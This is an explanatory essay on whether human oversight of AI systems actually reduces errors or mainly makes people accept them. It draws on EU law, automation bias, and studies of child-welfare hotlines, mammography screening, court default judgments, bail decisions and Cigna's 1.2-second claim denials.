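# Does Human Oversight of AI Reduce Errors, or Mainly Make People Accept AI?

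## What human oversight of AI means and what it is asked to do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can step in when it goes wrong. A doctor may check a computer's diagnosis before the patient hears it, or a recruiter may read the applications that software has ranked last. European law requires such oversight for AI in sensitive fields, and Ben Green's 2022 survey of policies on government algorithms found similar requirements elsewhere. Many companies also adopt it voluntarily. Lawmakers defend oversight mainly as a way to remove errors. Critics respond that reviewers remove few errors and mostly make people comfortable with the AI. Other defenders care less about the number of errors than about having a person who can answer for a decision, explain it and listen to an objection.

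In the In-Mind article *Human oversight of AI*, the psychologist Markus Langer and his co-authors Kevin Baum and Johann Laux ask which of two imaginary hospitals deserves more trust, and why. Both hospitals are short of staff and use an AI tool called DocBot to draw up treatment plans. AutoMedica carries out DocBot's plans automatically, while doctors at BetterTogether review the plans and may change them.

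Most people would probably pick BetterTogether, but their reasons could differ. One patient may think the doctors will catch DocBot's mistakes, while another may simply feel easier with a person involved. Whether the first patient is right depends on facts about the doctors that the patient has not seen. Langer and his co-authors suppose that DocBot gets nine diagnoses in ten right and doctors get eight. The doctors then have to pick out DocBot's one wrong diagnosis in ten while being wrong more often themselves. They may still manage it, since a doctor and a machine can fail on different patients, but reviewing every plan does not guarantee that they will.

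### What counts as oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a paper that came out of a 2025 research seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. They define human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's behavior and outputs, and intervene when warranted by their expertise, a set standard or a legal rule.

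The word "deliberate" excludes luck. A nurse who happens to notice an absurd dose helps the patient, but she is not overseeing DocBot. A doctor whom the hospital has assigned and trained to oversee it is doing so. Intervention takes both understanding and control, so the doctor must be able to judge whether a plan is wrong and to change it in the software. The work need not fall to one person. Gaube and colleagues spread it over several layers of an organisation, from the radiologist at the screen to the compliance officer.

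They judge oversight by its results, that is, by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. It can achieve this in three ways, each more demanding than the last:

- Handover: the human takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence.
- Error detection: the human recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy: the human corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, up to the point where human and AI together do better than either would alone. Researchers also call that last result complementarity.

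Handover requires the least human judgment, but it often assumes that the machine will detect its own limits. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists this among common false assumptions. A system may register high uncertainty and still continue because nobody built a mechanism for passing the case to a person.

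Two arrangements are common in practice. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect, as at BetterTogether. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system run and steps in when needed, as a driver does with a car's autopilot. The two differ mainly in how much time the person has to act. A doctor in the loop can hold a plan back overnight, while a driver has to notice the failure, understand it and act within seconds. The EDPS describes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot did not detect a white truck against a bright sky.

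A reviewer is the person who checks an AI's outputs, and an override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject one. An override can correct an error or introduce one. In an invented example, DocBot gets 100 of 1,000 plans wrong, and the doctors correct 40 of those but make 18 of the 900 good plans wrong. Their catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that they detect and correct, is 40%. Their false override rate, the share of correct outputs that they change into wrong ones, is 2%. BetterTogether ends up with 78 wrong plans, which is 22 fewer than AutoMedica and 122 fewer than doctors who work without AI and get 20% of plans wrong. Both comparisons are sound, so a claim that review "reduces errors" needs to state whether the baseline is the AI alone, the human alone, or the previous procedure.

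Reviewers can rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, and it lowers the catch rate. The EDPS points out that people defer to a system when the data are so specialised that they feel unqualified to object, and that some avoid overriding it because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Under-reliance is the tendency to reject or discount correct outputs, and it raises the false override rate. A hospital that trains its doctors only to be suspicious of DocBot may reduce automation bias but cause under-reliance.

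Some oversight is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome because the reviewer lacks time, information, skill or authority. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

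### What European law requires

Two European laws give the reviewer different roles. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Its *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision, according to the wording reprinted in EduVerse's *Automated individual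 decision-making*.

Human involvement matters at two points in Article 22. If a person takes part before the decision is made, the decision may no longer be "solely" automated, in which case the general right does not apply. Human intervention after the decision gives the affected person a hearing, which may reveal an error but has a broader purpose and helps only those who ask for it.

The word "solely" leaves open how much the human involved at the earlier stage must do. AutoMedica's plans are plainly automated, while BetterTogether's seem not to be. But if BetterTogether's doctors approve whatever DocBot proposes, the main difference between the two hospitals is a doctor's signature. The EDPS, which says it is not interpreting the law here, argues that such a process is in effect automated. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017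 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. When people rely that heavily on recommendations, the EDPS thinks the organisation should treat the system as fully automated. British law has since come closer to addressing what the human actually does. Its test, as given in *Article 22A*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the current UK text, is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

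The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a separate reform of data law, but member governments seem to have resisted. The campaign group European Digital Rights reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a Council compromise appeared to have removed the changes to the article's structure. A later draft, covered in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, restated the right in its preamble.

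The EU's AI Act goes much further into the reviewer's work. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, law enforcement and health care. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* gives oversight one aim: to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", above all those risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have done their part. Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must deliver it in such a way that the reviewer can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

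- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse what it produced;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

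For remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) makes the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, responsible for the reviewers' competence, training, authority and support.

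Statutes rarely name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although its causes lie partly in the system's design and partly in the setting where people use it. A provider can print a warning in DocBot's manual, but it cannot give BetterTogether's doctors another ten minutes per patient. Doctors may also over-rely on the system even when they know that people tend to do so.

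The larger gap is that Article 14 lists abilities but sets no required result, such as a minimum catch rate or a ceiling on false overrides. A doctor could have all five abilities and never override the system, and nobody could tell from the list alone whether her hospital had met the standard of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies the lack of a clear standard for when oversight is effective, or when a reviewer recognises automation bias, as an unsolved problem. Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, count oversight as effective only if it reduces harm, and the EDPS also looks for a tangible improvement in outcomes.

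Langer, Baum and Laux make a different criticism in In-Mind. They call the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" because it focuses almost entirely on reducing risk, for which they find the evidence weak, and neglects other things a reviewer might provide, such as transparency and a chance to contest the decision. That criticism seems fair of Article 14 alone, but less so of European law as a whole, since the GDPR already lets people contest some automated decisions.

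As of October 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it a week beforehand on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. These products include medical devices, so the later date would probably apply to DocBot. A model already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for Annex I products where the sector's own law gives equal or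 better protection.

### The effect on errors and the effect on acceptance

The Act is meant to promote the adoption of AI as well as protect people. Its first recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the law's reasons, lists the aim "to promote the uptake of human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" alongside a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 1*. The European Commission's *Article 1* shows that the binding text includes the same two aims. Recital 6, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 6 Human-centric technology*, mentions "the need to build trust".

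The legislators wrote "trustworthy", which describes the systems themselves, so none of this is an admission that oversight is a way to sell AI. They reasoned, sensibly, that reviewers lower the risk, that lower risk gives people grounds for trust, and that trust leads hospitals and patients to adopt the technology. But hospitals and patients can adopt it even when reviewers have not lowered the risk.

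Oversight may therefore have two effects, which should be measured separately. Its effect on errors is how much review changes the number and severity of wrong decisions, compared with a stated baseline. Its effect on acceptance is how much review changes people's willingness to use an AI system, be subject to its decisions or approve of its use. Researchers can measure the first by counting wrong treatment plans and the second by asking patients which hospital they would choose, but the patients' answers do not show how many plans were wrong.

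In the hospital example, oversight could increase acceptance without reducing errors. Suppose BetterTogether's doctors are so rushed that they sign every plan without reading it. Its patients would receive the same treatment as at AutoMedica, including the mistakes, but might trust it more because a doctor signed the form. If the doctors instead spoil good plans more often than they correct bad ones, errors will rise, and acceptance may rise too as long as nobody publishes the error rates.

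Suppose instead that the doctors read DocBot's plans carefully and correct many of them, but the hospital never mentions this and its letters say only that an AI system has determined the treatment. Patients are then safer but no more willing to accept DocBot's plans than before. The hospital might even lose some goodwill if it announced how many plans its doctors had needed to change.

Human oversight can do harm if it raises acceptance without reducing errors. The EDPS warns that both deployers and affected people may assume a reviewer will always notice when something goes wrong, and so may rely on the system too much. A hospital board that assumes this has less reason to test DocBot thoroughly before buying it, or to ask afterwards how often the doctors disagree with it.

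### Warranted trust

Whether higher acceptance is welcome depends on whether people's trust is warranted, meaning that it is based on what the system and its oversight actually achieve. One test is to imagine that BetterTogether's doctors stopped reading the plans and that patients could see this in the hospital's records. If the patients would then trust BetterTogether less, their trust depended at least partly on the review. If they would trust it just as much as long as a doctor was present, their trust had little to do with the review.

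People expect more than accuracy from a doctor in this position. In-Mind describes patients who assume that the doctor can explain DocBot's diagnosis, when it is as opaque to her as to them, and patients who assume that they could persuade her to change the plan, when she has no authority to do so. Trust in her can therefore be warranted in one respect and misplaced in another. A doctor who catches none of DocBot's errors but listens to objections and can act on them gives her patients good reason to expect that she will hear them out, but no reason to expect a better diagnosis.

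Warranted trust does not always favour the hospital with doctors, either. If AutoMedica published a well-audited record that was better than BetterTogether's, a patient who cared only about getting the right treatment would have good reason to choose AutoMedica. A patient who also wanted someone to explain the plan and answer for it might still choose BetterTogether, provided that its doctors could actually do so.

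## The view that human review catches what the machine gets wrong

Defenders of human review argue that doctors can correct enough of DocBot's mistakes to outweigh the good plans they spoil. While the AI Act was still a proposal, a researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine described the promise of oversight as people noticing and correcting "any kind of wrong algorithmic advice". Defenders expect reviewers to do this because reviewers have information the system lacks, make different mistakes, recognise unusual situations and can stop a failure before it spreads.

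### Why people might catch a machine's mistakes

An AI system works only with the data it receives. A doctor can also see that a patient is limping, or hear that she stopped taking her tablets last week. This extra information can be valuable even if the doctor is generally worse than DocBot at diagnosis, since it may concern the patients DocBot misdiagnoses. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that people may also weigh aims other than accuracy, such as equity.

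Doctors can catch DocBot's errors if they make different mistakes than it does. DocBot gets 900 of 1,000 plans right, and doctors working alone would get 800 right. Suppose that each plan is a choice between two treatments and that the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's. The doctors would choose correctly for 80 of the 100 patients DocBot gets wrong, leaving 20 for whom both are wrong. If the doctors always knew whose judgment to trust, the error rate would fall from 10% to 2%.

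But the doctors would also disagree with DocBot about 180 patients for whom it is right, which is more than two-thirds of the 260 disagreements in all. A doctor who insisted on her own view every time would make the results worse. She needs some further sign of who is right, which is why defenders of human review emphasize information that the system lacks.

Mammography offers some evidence that people and machines miss different things. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* compared an AI system's risk scores with the results of Norway's screening programme. Of the cancers that screening found, 1.8% were in the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores, so the AI would have missed them if it had dismissed those examinations. Yet 38% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a negative result,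 were in the top 10% of scores. The AI could therefore have drawn attention to some cancers that screening missed. How many is less certain, because an interval cancer may not have been visible at the time of screening, and the top 10% contained about 100,000 examinations, nearly all presumably from women without cancer.

The remaining two reasons concern failures rather than ordinary mistakes. A doctor who reads that an adult patient weighs 7 kg will suspect a typing error, while a program may calculate a tiny dose. Software also repeats a fault in every case it handles, whereas many doctors are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. A person who notices the pattern can switch the system off, but this takes time. Drivers have successfully taken over from autonomous cars that were getting into danger, according to The Parliament Magazine, but the car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018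 alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how trained workers respond to wrong advice in real cases. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that combines hundreds of pieces of administrative data into a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely the authorities are to remove a child from the home or to receive another report. If the score for removal reaches 18, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, although a worker can still decide against investigating with a supervisor's approval.

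*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) retrospectively recalculated the tool's scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. Some of the original scores were too low and others too high, though most were right or nearly right. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could score a family with a long record as if it had none. Other scores differed from the recalculated ones because the details of a case changed after the call. Nobody could ethically have introduced wrong scores as an experiment, since that would have meant misinforming the people who decide whether a child needs help.

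The workers followed correct scores more often than wrong ones. When the tool marked a case mandatory, they sent it for investigation 66% of the time overall, but only 57% of the time when the mark was a mistake. The difference was larger when scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the recalculated score was higher, and about 30% if it was not. They were about equally likely to send a case that should have been marked mandatory regardless of the score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

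Findings from the investigators' visits suggest that the workers had chosen well. More than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores in the 11–15 range later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Even In-Mind, whose authors doubt that oversight generally reduces risk, cites the study as a promising example.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two main reasons for the result. Workers still had the information from the call and could look up the family's correct history in the county's records. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. The researchers ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. They are also unsure whether it helped that the tool gave no explanation. If workers had seen its inputs, they might have noticed the zeros, or they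 might have decided that they no longer needed to check the original data.

But workers still followed mistaken "mandatory" labels more often than they rejected them. Outside the highest scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct overestimates, so some families may have faced an investigation because of a computer fault. The study also counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the same model would have produced with the right data. This leaves out cases where a model with perfect data still misjudges a family, and in those cases the worker may find no obvious contradiction in the records.

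The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong. A worker who paid little attention to the score and relied on the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they had not detected it. The study is therefore good evidence that people with their own information can limit the damage in individual cases, but weaker evidence that they can find a failure and stop it.

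To show that the workers reduced errors compared with the tool alone, the study would have to count the errors their overrides introduced as well as those they corrected. Workers declined to investigate about a third of the cases marked mandatory. Some of those decisions were surely right, especially as workers have to consider more than risk, but others may have left a child in danger. The investigation records cannot show how often either happened, because families the hotline turned away were not investigated.

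### Trials of people working with AI

Two more recent studies report better results when people have help from AI. The larger is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

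The expert panel's paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. This was 29% more cancers, with 44% less reading for radiologists. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This matters because a screening programme can also increase its count by finding growths that would never have caused harm.

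*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, the cancers that screening missed. The trial aimed to show that AI would not make these cancers more than 20% more common. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts, 82 and 93, under a headline about fewer missed cancers. The 12% difference could easily be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial does show that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure. AI-supported screening also found a larger share of the cancers present, 80.5% instead of 73.8%, and was no more likely to raise a false alarm.

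These are impressive results for AI-supported screening, but they compare radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. They show that AI can help radiologists, but not whether radiologists correct the AI. The trial could have produced the same figures even if radiologists had accepted the AI's judgment every time. MASAI reduced the amount of human reading by having one radiologist, instead of two, look at many women's images.

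The researchers could have answered the question directly by adding a third group in which the AI alone decided whom to recall. They could also record whether the AI flagged each woman's images at a fixed threshold, and compare that with the radiologists' decision and her later health. This would let them count the cancers that radiologists found after the AI missed them, and those that radiologists dismissed after the AI flagged them.

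Another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, came closer to this. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that AI alone and AI with one radiologist both performed on a par with two radiologists. Adding the first radiologist did not clearly improve on the AI, so the study gives defenders of human review less support than they might hope for. But "AI alone" may still have involved people, because in Dembrower's design an image with a high enough AI score went to a consensus conference, which could still decide against recalling the woman.

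The other study of AI assistance comes from the courts. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant the other side a default judgment without hearing a defence. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt-collection cases, and court attorneys have about four minutes to check each default judgment request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues examined 188 such judgments in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) and found that the court should have refused 4% of them because of serious defects and awarded less money in a further 10%.

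The researchers built an assistant from a large language model to help with these checks. It recommends whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages of the case file that the recommendation is based on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and gave them up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The gains were clearest on tasks that involve searching many pages for a particular fact. For example, students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors on the debt's balance at the time the original lender wrote it off.

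The main result again compares people with and without AI, but Worledge and colleagues also report how accurate the assistant was alone. Averaging the published figures for the seven requirements gives an accuracy of about 88% for unaided students, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant. Most of the improvement would therefore have happened without the students. Students with the assistant did one to three points better than the assistant alone on six requirements and slightly worse on the seventh. The researchers did not find this advantage statistically significant.

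The students corrected more than half of the assistant's errors, but accuracy rose by only about one point, so they must also have introduced many errors of their own. Some may have come from the time limit, because the website marked unfinished requirements as satisfied. Others were probably cases where students overrode the assistant when it was right. A court that looked only at the share of errors the students caught would overestimate how much they helped.

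A convincing test of the students' contribution would need more cases, especially defective ones. Only six of the 204 case reviews in each group involved a defect in the chain of ownership of the debt, so one or two decisions could substantially change the result for that requirement. The test would also need court staff working at their normal pace. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which could show whether staff keep checking the recommendations after the novelty wears off.

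### Comparing people who have AI with AI alone

Researchers often cannot let an AI system decide alone, for legal or ethical reasons. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) developed a way to learn something about how the system would perform if it did. Their method addresses what statisticians call the selective labels problem, also present in the hotline records, in which a decision often determines which outcomes anyone can later observe. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released without it.

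In one method, researchers choose at random the cases in which the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation, and they keep the person affected from knowing whether it was shown. Any difference in outcomes between the two groups of cases must then come from the recommendation's effect on the decisions. Researchers can use this difference to calculate how much the recommendation changes the rate of wrong decisions, even though the rate itself remains unknown. For AI alone, the method usually gives a range of possible results, but the range can be narrow enough to show whether AI alone or a human decision-maker does better.

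Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a formula based mainly on criminal history recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decisions differed from the formula's recommendations in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen them and in about 25% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge more accurate. The formula alone tended to do worse than the judge, mostly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended. Replacing the judge with a large language model also led to worse decisions.

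This supports the claim that a person can remove a machine's errors, since the judge with the formula outperformed the formula alone. But that correction may have little value, because the judge did just as well without the formula, and the county could have avoided the formula's errors by not using it. Grimon and Mills add that the trial evaluated only one judge.

Their own trial gives defenders a better example, because the algorithm helped there too. In a sample of 4,681, they randomly chose the reported families for which child-protection teams could consult a risk score. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams could consult the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers did not simply follow the score, since they investigated more of the children who were later harmed but not more of those with high scores.

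Grimon and Mills think workers judged something the algorithm did not predict, using information it did not have. The score estimated how likely the authorities were to place a child in foster care within two years. Workers could also consider whether an investigation would make a difference, which depends on what has recently changed in the family and what help it already receives. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score drew attention to such details. The gains were concentrated in the more complicated cases.

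The researchers estimate that workers with the score were more accurate and more equitable than the algorithm would have been alone. If so, the workers and the algorithm complemented each other, as defenders of human review predict. But the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided by itself, because the law and practical constraints ruled it out. The advantage over the algorithm, unlike the fall in injuries, is therefore a calculation and not an experimental result. A trial of full automation would settle the matter, but few people would want their county to run one.

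### Whether the old procedure is the right comparison

Defenders of human review can reasonably reply that a hospital or court usually has people doing the job already and is deciding whether to give them AI. It rarely chooses between AI with a reviewer and AI without one. In Sweden, the alternative to MASAI's procedure was two radiologists without AI, and MASAI's procedure found more cancers. In Los Angeles debt cases, the alternative was an attorney with four minutes. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample drawn by Worledge and colleagues, including six with major defects. If people with AI make fewer mistakes than the procedure they replace, the public benefits whether or not the people are responsible for the improvement.

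This is a good argument for adopting the combination, and it makes the lack of an AI-only group less damaging than it first appears. But a screening programme that adopts MASAI's procedure will soon have to decide how many radiologists to keep and what they should do. It may ask, for example, whether the remaining radiologist needs to read the images with the lowest scores. Comparing the new procedure with the old one cannot answer that. For those images, the programme would need to know how many cancers the radiologist finds that the AI missed, and how many healthy women she recalls for further tests.

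## The view that human review mainly makes AI acceptable

Critics of human oversight object that lawmakers have required review without first finding out how many errors reviewers catch. Lawmakers have assumed that reviewers will notice when an AI's output is wrong. If reviewers do not, the critics argue, the requirement leaves most errors in place and gives officials, companies and the public a reason to worry less about them.

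### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight for algorithms in government. He found three approaches:

- Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 22 of the GDPR is the best-known example.
- Some stress that officials keep their discretion, so that a judge or caseworker may depart from what the algorithm recommends.
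- Some require "meaningful" human involvement, which means that officials must be able to override the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information too. Article 14 of the AI Act, still a proposal when Green was writing, takes this approach.

Green thinks all three fail. A restriction on fully automated decisions covers few systems, because most government algorithms advise an official. An agency can also avoid the restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Officials with discretion may use it badly. Requiring meaningful involvement helps only if people can do what is required, and Green thinks the evidence shows they mostly cannot.

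One of his examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis had appealed his sentence because the judge consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The program's maker kept its workings secret. The court let judges keep using the scores, but it required written warnings about the program's limits and expected judges to use their discretion with each defendant. It relied on judges to make up for the program's defects without evidence that they could. A judge who reads that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

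The research available to Green suggested that people rely too much on algorithms in some settings and too little in others, and that they are poor at judging how accurate a prediction is. Explanations of an algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help, and sometimes made people more willing to follow bad advice.

Under-reliance is easy to mistake for diligence. Suppose BetterTogether's doctors corrected 40 of DocBot's 100 wrong plans but also spoiled 40 of the 900 good ones. They would have changed 80 plans and still left 100 wrong. The hospital could correctly cite the 80 changes as proof that its doctors were paying attention, but the review would not have reduced the number of errors.

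Green criticizes policymakers for prescribing human review as a general safeguard without evidence that it would work where they prescribed it. This criticism can hold even if some reviewers help. A claim that reviewers never help would be too strong, because the hotline workers in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also notes that researchers still dispute the evidence on over-reliance and under-reliance.

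He then argues that ineffective review itself does harm by legitimising algorithms that governments should not be using. An agency that faces complaints about a biased or inaccurate tool can reply that an official makes the final decision. Because that sounds like a remedy, the agency may never have to show that the tool is good enough. A hospital board could similarly buy DocBot without checking whether doctors reduce its error rate enough, if the rules require only that doctors be present.

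This thinking remains common in American policy. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says human review is fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, in both the White House's policy framework and new state legislation. He calls its logic "politically reassuring" and thinks the assumption behind it needs much closer scrutiny.

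### Who takes the blame

Oversight requirements can also shift responsibility away from the people who chose or built an algorithm. On this point, Green cites the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who wrote in 2019 about the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a collision. In an automated system, the moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

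Suppose a doctor at BetterTogether has thirty seconds to review each plan and approves one that harms a patient. DocBot's maker can truthfully say that it sold an aid for doctors, who remain in charge, and the hospital can truthfully say that a doctor approved the plan. But the doctor's name is on the form, even though she did not choose DocBot, could not have tested it and did not set the schedule.

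Green's real-world example is Detroit, where the police responded to criticism of their facial recognition system by blaming its operators. The operators may have deserved some of the blame, since an investigator who treats a possible match as proof makes a serious mistake. But if many investigators would make the same mistake, the department could have foreseen it when it adopted the software, and disciplining one investigator will not prevent the next wrong match.

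Whether a reviewer is a moral crumple zone therefore depends on how much she could have done. It would be fair to hold a doctor responsible if she had an hour, the full file and the authority to refuse. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, proposes seven criteria for telling such a reviewer from one who merely rubber-stamps a machine's output, whom he calls "a human fig-leaf for automated decisions".

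### The argument step by step

The critics' case can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewers seldom correct an AI's errors, or they introduce about as many as they correct.
2. People accept AI more readily when a person reviews it, whether or not that person corrects anything.
3. Policymakers want more people and organisations to use AI.
4. The requirement for human review therefore works chiefly as reassurance.

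The first two premises are empirical claims about how oversight affects errors and acceptance. The third is about what policymakers want, so the evidence for it has to come from what they write and do.

The conclusion can mean either that the requirement's main effect is to reassure people or that policymakers adopted it to reassure them. The first two premises are enough to support the claim about effects, even if every legislator sincerely expected reviewers to catch errors. The third premise matters only for the claim about purpose. Green's argument does not depend on that premise, because a false sense of security is dangerous even if no one meant to create it.

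The claim that human review "chiefly" makes AI acceptable compares two effects that have no common scale. Nobody can say whether a ten-point rise in patients' willingness to use DocBot is larger than a fall of ten wrong plans per thousand. The claim is clearest where review has almost no effect on errors and a large effect on acceptance.

The first premise compares reviewed AI with the AI alone, so it could be true even where errors have fallen. If a hospital replaced its unaided doctors with DocBot and a doctor who approved every plan, wrong plans would drop from 200 per thousand to 100, but the doctor's review would have caused none of that drop.

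### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Claim reviews at the American health insurer Cigna are an example of human review with no realistic chance of catching an error. Insurance rules in many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had built a system that let its doctors sign off on these rejections without opening the patient's file.

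The system, PXDX, compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches, and one said signing 50 took about ten seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

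That comes to about 100 hours for all 300,000 claims. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. If she had spent two minutes on each, she would have needed about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

One of her denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna wrote that it was not medically necessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal.

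Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It repeatedly declined to explain further. Cigna also said that the reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays and do not deny anyone care. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that two Cigna health plan members later sued in California over the system and Cigna called their lawsuit "highly questionable".

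The figures measure how fast the doctors worked, but not how many of the denials were wrong. A mismatch between a test and a diagnosis can be a good reason not to pay. The figures also don't include an override rate, the share of proposed denials that doctors refused to sign. But a doctor with about a second and no patient file cannot tell a good denial from a bad one, so any override would have been close to a guess.

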